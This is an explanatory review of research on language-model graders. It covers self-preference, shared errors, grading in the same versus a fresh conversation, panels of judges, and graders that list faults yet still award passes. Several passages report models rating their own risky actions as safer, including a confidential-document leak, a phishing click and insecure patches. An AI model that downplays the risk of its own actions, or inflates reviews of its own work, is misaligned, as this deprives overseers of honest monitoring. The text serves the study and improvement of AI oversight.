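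We can test for this by giving the grader the same mistake in text by another author. A grader that shares the error will pass the mistake in both versions, while one that recognises or prefers its own writing should be stricter with the other author's version. A different grader without the error about spelt should catch the mistake in both.

Mahbub and Feng found evidence for shared error by accident. After the synonym edits had worked, they had each grader paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's own style. If recognition or familiarity explained self-preference, this should have reduced it, but self-preference rose. With no difference in style to go on, the graders seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

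The models also became better at identifying their own answers. This suggests that the recognition question partly measures agreement, which makes the correlations between recognition and self-preference harder to interpret.

Style still had some influence of its own. In another test, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations, so that the rival's correct choice came with an explanation in the grader's own reasoning style and the grader's wrong choice came with one in the rival's. The three stronger models then picked the correct choice more often, but the two weaker ones became less accurate, apparently because the rival's explanation made their original wrong choice more convincing.

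Graders from different companies share some errors too. Pombal and colleagues looked at code tests that all twelve of their models had failed. Five graders from different families agreed somewhat in their verdicts, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correct verdict was always "fail", so they must have passed some of the same broken programs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites 2025 research in which graders favoured models that behave like them, as we would expect if similar models make similar mistakes.

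But shared error can't easily explain all self-preference, because some of it remained when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitute answers with the same wrong result as the grader's own. A grader that simply missed the mistake should have treated both answers alike, although the reasoning behind them may have differed.

There is also a difference between a model that can't see its mistake and one that could see it but doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. If the model corrects the user's error but continues past its own, it clearly has the knowledge it needs. Tsui defined the "self-correction blind spot" as

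blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own response ÷ accuracy after the same error from the user)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message and in 20% when the error is in its own response, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. Some of the errors were very simple, such as 1 + 1 = 3.

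Tsui suspected that the blind spot came from the training data, because the typical example used to train such models doesn't show anyone correcting a mistake they made. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure doesn't apply to them.

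By contrast, when Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever those errors appeared, as shared error predicts, although Tsui notes that a model might instead have had the knowledge and failed to use it.

These experiments measured whether a model went on to reach the right answer, so they don't show how often a grader passes flawed finished work. They do suggest that prompting a model to check again can help when it already has the information needed to correct the error. The model that treats spelt as gluten-free lacks that information, so it needs an outside source or a different grader.

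### What happens when the grader knows the author

The explanations so far concern graders that see only the text, but a grader may also respond to being told who wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues tested this in 2024 by labelling summaries with their authors' names. On the XSUM dataset, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names but 0.32 with swapped names. On CNN/DailyMail the swap made little difference (0.94 and 0.89), and Llama 2 did not respond to it on either dataset. Real names carry reputations, so GPT-4 may have treated the name "GPT-4" as a sign of quality rather than as its own.

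In August 2026, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed the names and the writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, writing no text of their own. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The same models graded the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Their grades for unlabelled selections showed no significant self-preference after adjustment. The study then paired selections that a grader had scored about equally and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model".

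The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. Who had really made the selection had no significant effect. All ten graders scored work higher when it carried the "own" label, but they got there in different ways. Compared with their unlabelled scores:

- Six graders, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. For Gemini, the changes were +0.30 and −0.34.
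- Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores by 0.28 under the "own" label and barely changed them under the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also raised its scores only for supposed work of its own.
- GPT-5.5 did the reverse, leaving its "own" scores almost unchanged and lowering the others by 0.34.
- Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but lowered them more for another model's work.

Familiarity can't explain this, because the graders saw identical selections under both labels. The study also argues that familiarity should have produced self-preference in the unlabelled test, since each model made characteristic selections. This argument is weaker, because a model that prefers predictable wording may not also prefer certain combinations of other people's sentences.

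The label effect doesn't prove the recognition explanation either, because it shows how graders respond to information about the author, not whether they identify the author from unlabelled text.

When the study repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label may not matter much for every task, since it had little effect in the code reviews of Khullar and colleagues. Judging story ingredients or research ideas may leave more room for a label to sway the verdict than judging a security flaw does.

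### How to tell the causes apart

A developer who sees a grader favouring its own work can change one thing at a time:

- **Rewrite the style and keep the content.** If the grader becomes less generous, it was responding to recognition, familiarity or both. To separate them, compare its own work with equally good work by others that has the same perplexity. Equal treatment points to familiarity, and a remaining preference for its own points towards recognition.
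- **Change the label and keep the text.** If the score moves, the grader is responding to what it has been told about the author. Removing the label should remove this effect, but the grader may still favour its own unlabelled work.
- **Change the author and keep the mistake.** If the grader passes the same mistake in a stranger's work but catches other mistakes, shared error is the likely cause. If it passes most mistakes of every kind, it is simply lenient.
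- **Change the grader and keep the work.** If an unrelated model catches a mistake that the first grader passes in anyone's work, that supports shared error. If the second model passes it too, the two may share the false belief, so check the mistake against a test or a human expert.

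## Grading in the same conversation, a fresh one, or with another model

Once a model has built the bakery page, a developer can get a grade for it in four ways:

- in the same reply that contains the page
- in a later turn of the same conversation
- in a fresh conversation with the same model
- from a different model, or a panel of several

Grading in the same conversation takes less computation because the provider can reuse its work on the earlier turns. The grader also receives the user's request and everything the generator wrote while producing the finished page. In a fresh conversation, it receives only what the developer passes on. A different model also differs from the generator in knowledge and habits.

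### The same work in two places

Khullar and colleagues compared the three options that use a single model, testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the same-turn format, the model produces work and rates it in one reply. In the later-turn format, the work is in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline, identical work is in a user's message in a new conversation.

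In the main coding test, the models wrote patches for real software issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve. They rated each patch's correctness, and the project's tests showed which patches worked.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that the grader rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

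The AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. These figures seem to be for GPT-5 rating its own patches, not an average over the ten models.

Being equally generous to every page doesn't change a grader's AUROC. If the grader adds two points to every score, the pages stay in the same order, and the developer can correct for it by raising the pass mark two points. The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones. Suppose a working bakery page gets 8 in either setting, while a broken one gets 4 in a fresh conversation and anything from 4 to 9 in the conversation that produced it. No pass mark will then reliably separate the two.

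The models also rated their insecure patches as less risky and approved them more often when the patches were presented as their own work. Approvals rose most in the later-turn format, although Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is generally strongest in the same turn. Waiting a turn before asking for the grade is therefore not a reliable fix.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times more common than reversals in the other direction. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models forced to click a phishing link then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

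Telling a grader who wrote the patch had much less effect than moving the patch. When an insecure patch stayed in the user's message and only the stated author changed, a model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Stated authorship had more effect in other cases. It changed the grades for the story ingredients described earlier, and in *Who Flips?* (2026) seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when a counterargument was presented as their own earlier reasoning. But deleting "you wrote this" from a prompt won't help much if the work is still in the model's own turn.

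Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of a patch, but longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

All the tests used short, simple exchanges with models from 2024 and 2025. The effect may be larger or smaller in current models or in coding sessions that run for hours.

### Why tests on other models' work miss the problem

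Developers usually test a grader on stored work with known results, most of it written by people or other models. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias entirely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own work. A developer who saw that number would think it safe to ask for a grade at the end of the conversation, and might set a pass mark far too low for the grader's own broken patches.

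That comparison changes the grader as well as the author, so Claude may just be less prone to the bias than GPT-5. To check, Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches. Ratings were inflated mainly when the grader had written the patch.

Tests with stored work can even suggest the opposite bias. In one test, models judged the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, and seven of the ten rated the essays *more* harmful on average when they were presented as the grader's own. The exception was the computer-use scenarios, where models judged prewritten actions more leniently when the conversation presented them as theirs.

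In a better test, the grader produces new work and rates it in the same setup planned for real use. The developer then compares the ratings with unit test results or expert labels. This takes more effort than reusing a stored set of labelled work, because each new model or prompt needs its own batch.

### What a fresh conversation removes

A model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, using questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose between two answers and then could change its choice, usually after some advice. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, but only 13.1% when they showed it.

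In an easier task, the researchers replaced the model's visible answer with a wrong one, and the model corrected it about three-quarters of the time, so it wasn't blindly copying. Its tendency to stick with the visible answer disappeared when the researchers said that the answer came from another model. The model therefore seems to be committed to its own earlier choice. A fresh conversation removes that commitment because the grader no longer sees that it made the choice.

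A fresh conversation can't remove a grading fault that comes from the model or the text. The style is still familiar to the model, and a model that wrongly treats spelt as gluten-free will repeat the error. A model that grades all work leniently will still do so. The self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found in GPT-5 didn't depend on the programs appearing in its earlier turns.

The AUROC figures may also overstate the practical gain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in a total of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song scored each review by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that were planted) with recall (the share of planted errors that the review reported).

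| Review by the same model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, but its small lead over a single review in the same conversation could be due to chance (p = 0.26). The fresh review raised fewer false alarms but didn't find more of the errors. Some of the false alarms may have been real defects that nobody had planted.

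This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' findings. Song's errors came from separate sessions, so the reviewer in the original conversation had not made them there and had less of its own work there to favor. Song also asked for a list of faults, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating or an approval. Song's evidence is weak in any case. The records contain no raw model output, and Song excluded one run because its findings might not have been raw output. Including that run would have made the fresh review's lead over the single review statistically significant.

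In the table, fresh graders' reviews scored higher when the grader didn't see the original request, but that difference could also be chance (p = 0.057). Without the request, a grader has no record that the bakery wanted an order form. It seems sensible to give the grader the request and the finished work, but not the generator's reasoning or its claims of success.

### Hiding the author

If a grader favours its own style, a developer could disguise the work before grading it. Mahbub and Feng found that swapping two words for synonyms made graders somewhat better at rejecting their own wrong answers. But the swap barely affected how often Kimi K2 identified its own answers, which was 67.0% of the time before the swap and 65.9% after it.

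Disguising a grader's own answer can also make the grader reject it when it is right. Across all questions where exactly one answer was correct, accuracy rose for six of nine graders and fell for three. The changes ranged from a gain of 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to a loss of 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger graders.

Mahbub and Feng had an outside model rewrite programs in a different style. After the rewriting, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at comparing its own failed programs with working ones by GPT-4o rose from 39% to 50%, while Llama-3.1-70B's stayed at 37%. The researchers discarded the roughly 2% of rewritten programs whose output had changed. A developer without tests might miss such a change and grade a different program from the one the generator wrote.

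These experiments may also overstate how much bias there is to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the reading-comprehension test with their control for difficult questions, they found that most of the apparent self-preference came from difficulty with the questions. It disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and shrank from 35.3% to 6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout.

Disguising the style doesn't suit the bakery page, because the style is part of what the grader has to judge. It also can't help with shared error, which became more influential when Mahbub and Feng removed the differences in style.

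### Using a different model

A different model doesn't have the generator's style and may not share its false beliefs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much grading with a different model helps, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each grader reasoned step by step and then judged an answer correct or incorrect.

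They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are right, and 75% of the answers the grader accepts are right. The gain is 15 points, which is roughly the improvement a developer would get by having the generator try again until the grader accepts an answer.

On average, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of models in other families (a family is a developer's set of related models, such as Qwen3). Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Among graders from other families, those whose own solutions resembled those of the model being graded accepted more wrong answers.

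Checking their own answers brought almost no gain for the strongest reasoning models tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The comparison is a little unfair to self-grading. If a model is right 90% of the time, grading can raise its accuracy by at most 10 points. A strong model therefore has little room to improve when it checks itself, while the other families it checks include much weaker models that make more mistakes, which may also be more obvious. Graders also accept wrong answers more often when they come from similar models. This is better evidence for choosing a dissimilar grader, though it is only a correlation.

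The new grader also has to be good at the task. In a follow-up experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work to models from other companies. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.3%, not significantly better than the 28.6% of a fresh Claude conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reached only 24.0%.

In the main comparison, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song's automatic matching may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it compared them with Korean descriptions and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

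An outside model makes its own errors. Song attributed about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge, most often a claim that one of the generator's real features or tools didn't exist. A developer who automatically sends every complaint back to the generator could remove things that work.

### Panels of graders

A panel combines several graders' scores or votes so that no single model decides the result. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed this when most evaluations relied on one large model such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large grader, showed less bias towards its members' own outputs, and cost less than a seventh as much.

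A panel dilutes self-preference. If the model that built the bakery page is on a panel of three and overrates the page by 3 points, the average rises by 1 point. Mahbub and Feng recommend leaving that model off the panel, which removes its bias, but related models may still favour the page. *Who Judges Matters* tested four families of open models on 9,312 comparisons. It compared how different graders judged the same family, so that better answers couldn't be mistaken for favouritism. All four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the membership of a panel balanced across the families altered the winner in 18.5% of comparisons.

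Panels are much less effective against leniency and shared error. Suppose three graders each pass 20% of broken pages. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will pass only about 10%. If they all miss the same pages, the majority will still pass 20%, no better than a single grader.

Real graders are closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors coincide when one model votes several times, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that all the votes fail together. On one benchmark, Qwen3 models scored 0.94–0.97 and MiniMax 0.66–0.71. A standard formula from statistics converts this correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

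independent votes = number of votes ÷ (1 + (number of votes − 1) × ρ)

By this formula, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth about 1.05 independent votes, and five from MiniMax about 1.3 to 1.4. Panels that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. This fits the test by Jain and colleagues, in which voting caught few of the invalid comments.

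Other biases can be larger than a judge's bias towards models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. A panel won't cancel out this position bias if all its members favour the same position, so each comparison still has to be run in both orders.

### Is a separate grader easier to make sceptical?

In the report for Anthropic, Rajasekaran says that tuning a separate grader to be sceptical is "far more tractable" than making a generator critical of its own work. Many developers now use separate graders, but Rajasekaran didn't run a controlled comparison, in which a self-grading agent would get the same examples, tools and rounds of prompt revision as the separate grader, and the false passes of both would be counted.

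The report does compare complete systems. A single agent built a game maker in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. A system with a planner, a generator and a separate grader built one that could be played, at over 20 times the cost. The better result can't be credited to the separate grader alone, because the planner had also expanded the one-sentence request into a detailed specification, and the generator and grader had agreed on what to test before each stage.

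There are still good reasons to believe part of the claim. Khullar and colleagues isolated the benefit of moving the work out of the grader's own turn. A developer can also tell a separate grader to assume that the bakery page is broken without changing how the generator builds pages. And a generator is likely to act on outside criticism. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice lowered the model's confidence at least twice as much as it should have, even when the model could see its own answer. A sceptical grader is therefore influential, but a false alarm could also lead the generator to abandon correct work.

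None of this shows that scepticism is easier to *tune* in a separate grader. Rajasekaran's grader was itself a Claude model judging Claude's work, and after several rounds of revision it still missed layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored.

The value of a separate grader also depends on how hard the task is for the generator. When Rajasekaran moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the newer model could do more of the work reliably on its own, and the grader became an unnecessary expense for that work. It was still useful on the parts of a build near the limit of what the generator could do.

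## Why a grader can list real faults and still award a pass

A separate, sceptical grader helps only if its verdict follows from what it finds. The testing agent in Rajasekaran's report found real faults and approved the work anyway. Other researchers have reported similar behaviour in graders of school mathematics, code and scientific papers.

### Finding, weighing and deciding

Judging a piece of work takes three steps: finding its faults, weighing how much each one matters, and deciding on a score or verdict. Suppose the bakery page should fail because its "Order" button is dead. If the grader never clicks the button and passes the page as finished, it has failed at finding. If it clicks the button and notes that nothing happens, but lists this among small improvements for a later version, it has found the fault but failed at weighing it. If it reports a critical fault that stops all sales,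 but still gives the page 7 out of 10 when the pass mark is 6, it has failed at deciding.

A grader can list real faults and still award a pass because it misjudges how serious they are, or because its verdict doesn't follow from its own judgment. These problems need different repairs. If the grader underrates a dead button, it needs a rule about how serious that fault is. A grader that already calls the fault critical needs something to turn that judgment into a fail, such as a program that applies a pass rule. It is often hard to tell which problem has occurred, because graders tend to name a fault without saying how much it counted.

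Many scores are inflated because the grader missed the faults, rather than because it found them and passed the work anyway. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had GPT-4o mark papers that other models had written for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it still scored every paper higher than the examining committee did, and its highest and lowest scores were only 5 points apart. Its scores were too high mainly because it overlooked most of the many legal and logical weaknesses the committee had listed.

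### Marking students' mathematics

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, give the most detailed account of graders that find an error but deduct too few marks for it. They collected 224 real exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and had four models mark them. Each grader saw the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and the student's answer. It had to work through the student's steps before giving a score.

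The researchers compared these scores with an expert's and asked a second person to mark 50 of the answers without seeing the first marks. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between two sets of scores, so a single four-point gap counts as much as sixteen one-point gaps.

| Marker | Mean squared error | Same score as the expert | Off by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human (50 answers) | 0.18 | 82.0% | 0% |
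| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A vague marking scheme can't explain most of this, since two people using the same scheme nearly always agreed.

Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least 2 points on 64 answers. A model sorted these by cause and experts corrected the sorting:

- 26 were about severity. Gemini often gave marks for later steps that rested on an earlier mistake, where the expert gave none.
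- 20 were about rigour. The student's argument had a logical gap, such as a missing condition, and the expert took off more for it.
- 18 were about process, such as skipped steps or undefined variables.

The researchers had a further category for valid methods that the marking scheme didn't foresee, but none of the 64 cases belonged there.

These groups don't correspond exactly to finding and weighing faults, because Gemini sometimes missed a logical gap and sometimes noted it but deducted few marks. The four cases that Mao and colleagues reproduce in full are more informative. In one, the student had to simplify 2 sin *x* cos *x*, which equals sin 2*x*, but wrote 2 sin 2*x*. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error", then gave full marks for two parts of the question that it considered independent of the mistake and partial marks for the later steps. Its total was 11 out of 14, while the expert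 gave 2.

In another case, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before concluding that it was geometric, and then miscounted the terms of a sum. Gemini identified both faults. It took off one mark for the missing proof and three for the sum, giving 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

The other two cases are less clear. In one, Gemini didn't find the fault. It mistook a fragment for a complete alternative method and gave it 7 marks instead of 1. In the other, it gave 14 marks instead of 9 to an answer with missing algebra. It noticed that the student hadn't written the algebra out, but reasoned that mentioning the law of cosines implied it.

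Teachers sometimes carry an error forward, so that a student loses marks for it only once. Gemini's 11 out of 14 fits that practice, but this exam did not use it. Mao and colleagues conclude that in the two cases where Gemini named the key error, the problem was more with scoring errors than with detecting them.

Students wrote every answer, so this is leniency towards people's work, not self-preference. The same four graders also marked 224 solutions written by models, and their grades for these were more accurate. Gemini's mean squared error on them was 1.24. Mao and colleagues call this difference a potential "in-group bias", but squared error doesn't distinguish grades that are too high from grades that are too low, so it doesn't show that the graders were kinder to models. They may have found the models' mistakes easier to follow.

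### Praise for a defect

Wahi ran graders in production on legal documents and code, and describes their failures in a field report. In Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, one grader rated whole codebases from 1 to 5 for qualities such as robustness and readability. Three of its ratings stand out:

- A backend service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under load. The grader gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1.
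- A user-interface component subscribed to events and never unsubscribed, so memory use kept growing. The grader gave it 4 overall and the human gave it 2.
- A utility library contained live passwords and discarded every error silently. The grader gave it 4 and approvingly described the error handling as defensive.

The grader may have missed the faults in the first two codebases. In the library, though, it had clearly looked at the error handling but mistook code that hides failures for code that guards against them. Wahi points out that telling such a grader to look more closely wouldn't help, since it had already looked at the right lines.

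Weighing faults badly can also make a grader too strict. One contract clause in Wahi's tests had an illegal 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, and a stray semicolon. The agent under test flagged the illegal term, but the grader failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

### Peer reviews that list weaknesses and recommend acceptance

Scientific peer review pairs a written list of weaknesses with a numerical score, so it is a natural place to look for mismatches between the two. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review the same versions of 50 papers that human reviewers had seen for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The average score was 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from both Llama 4 Scout and a Qwen3 model.

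GPT-5 found roughly as much wrong with the papers as a human reviewer would, but scored them 2.5 points higher. It raised about 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised between them, whereas a single human reviewer raised about 27% of those raised by the others. Its reviews were more than seven times as long, however, and once Fichtl and colleagues adjusted for the number of concerns in each review, GPT-5 and the humans were about level. GPT-5's scores still correlated with the human scores (0.62), while the scores from Llama and Qwen were almost the same for accepted and rejected papers.

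Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, also found inflated scores at ICLR 2026. A GPT reviewer gave an average score of 7.3 and a Claude reviewer 6.1, while humans gave 4.3. Their analysis of the wording suggests a more innocent reason why a review might list many weaknesses and still give a high score. The models often asked the same questions whatever the paper was about. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A reviewer would be right not to lower a paper's score for a complaint that applies equally well to every other paper.

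The inflation also isn't universal. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested newer models on 300 papers from the same conference. The median scores for accepted and rejected papers were:

| Reviewer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 6 |

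GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were harsher than the human reviewers on the papers that the conference had chosen for talks. The models and humans raised several of the same kinds of weakness, though the models focused more on missing comparisons with other methods and the humans more on computing costs. The two studies used different prompts as well as different models, so it isn't clear which difference removed the inflation. But a model can evidently write long critiques without giving high scores.

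### How common is the mismatch?

Researchers have published many examples of graders listing real faults and still awarding a pass, but very few measurements of how often this happens. In one of those few, a planted-error experiment by Liu and colleagues, the mismatch occurred in every package where the auditor flagged the planted contradiction, but the experiment covered only one auditor and one kind of error.

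*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how well models remember facts about a user, puts a much lower upper limit on how often a mismatch between reasoning and verdict leads to a wrong verdict. A grader named POLLUX gave wrong verdicts on 77 of 1,543 questions (5.0%). A linguist read all 77 and found that some followed mostly plausible reasoning that pointed to the opposite verdict. Mismatches therefore caused wrong verdicts on fewer than 5% of the questions. POLLUX was judging whether answers were correct, a fairly narrow task that leaves less room for weighing faults than judging a web page or a research paper does.

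The best measurement comes from a fact-checking study, *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), which gave models a claim and a set of evidence and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The instructions included a detailed explanation of the "conflicting" verdict, three examples of it and a rule against picking a side when it applied. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four recent models still picked a side in 21% to 48% of cases.

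Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence on each claim was materially two-sided. The two models that gave valid results on this test answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims where picking a side was right. So when these models wrongly picked a side, they could usually recognise the conflict, but their verdicts didn't reflect it. The test doesn't prove that they recognised the conflict when choosing the verdict. The "conflicting" labels also come from an existing dataset, and nobody has independently checked them.

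Measurements inside the models also suggest that some of the information a grader computes may never affect its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained simple classifiers on graders' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. On LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers, the graders' own verdicts picked the better answer 48% of the time, compared with 85% for the best classifiers. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, both scored about 55%. A trained classifier can exploit information that the grader itself cannot use, so the gap on LLMBar is only suggestive.

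### Does the grader lack a rule about severity?

The simplest explanation is that nobody told the grader how many marks to deduct for each fault. Human examiners also disagree about this. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from the Thai bar exam that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1 mark because of the omission. The other two gave 7 and 8, and one of them considered the section implicit in the reasoning. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noted the missing citation and gave 5.5 or 6. Those marks are hard to call inconsistent with the fault the models noted, since two of the three examiners gave higher ones.

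If a missing rule were the whole explanation, stating one should fix the problem. Wahi tried this while tuning the codebase grader over six rounds. In each round, Wahi changed the instructions and measured how often the grader's scores for 54 codebases exactly matched the reference scores, and how many points apart the two were on average.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
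| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, aimed at leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The caps in rounds 3 and 5 were severity rules for the defects that the grader had underrated, but exact agreement was no better than in round 1. This is limited evidence against severity rules, because each cap covered one kind of defect, which may have affected only a few of the 54 codebases, and the grader had to apply the caps itself. Wahi proposes making the caps mandatory once a second model has verified the defect, but hasn't tested this.

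Other attempts to instruct the grader also fell short. Mao and colleagues showed their graders two examples of human marking for the same problem, but Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro each still matched the expert on fewer than 40% of answers. Adding a verification stage raised the share of Gemini's scores that were off by 2 points or more, from 28.7% to 34.8%. Liu and colleagues gave their auditor scoring instructions, and it didn't follow them either. A severity rule is still useful even though a grader may not follow it, because without one there is no way to say that the grader gave a fault the wrong weight.

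### Do strengths make up for faults?

A grader might give a page with lovely photographs and a broken button an overall grade of 7 because the photographs make up for the button. Wahi's grader seems to have done something similar when it praised the naming in a program that would crash.

A separate test by Baumann and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave a model the source text of each paper and an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper without doing any new research. AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. Since the science was no better, the improved presentation must have offset some of its faults in the scores. However, the model had seen the first review, so it may also have used it to word the paper in ways that avoided specific complaints.

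Strengths can offset faults in an itemised grade too, if the marks are simply added up. Gemini's 11 out of 14 for the trigonometry answer was a sum of marks for separate parts, and the major error lowered the total only a little because the answer still got marks for the other parts.

### Does training make graders agreeable?

Developers train models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people may like to hear that they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three large datasets. The preferred answers were more agreeable in all three, by about 7 to 11 percentage points in two datasets and 1.5 to 3.4 in the third. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how training can amplify this tendency. A reward model (the model that scores answers during training) learns from these choices to give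 agreement higher scores, and the model in training learns to agree even with false statements.

Researchers disagree about when in training models develop sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in several open models. Sycophancy was already high after the models had learned from example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then raised some measures of sycophancy and lowered others.

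None of this research tested graders, and the findings may not apply to them. A sycophantic model agrees with the person it is talking to, but in the mathematics experiment nobody in the conversation had claimed that the student was right. A grader might still treat "pass" as the pleasant answer, but that would need evidence.

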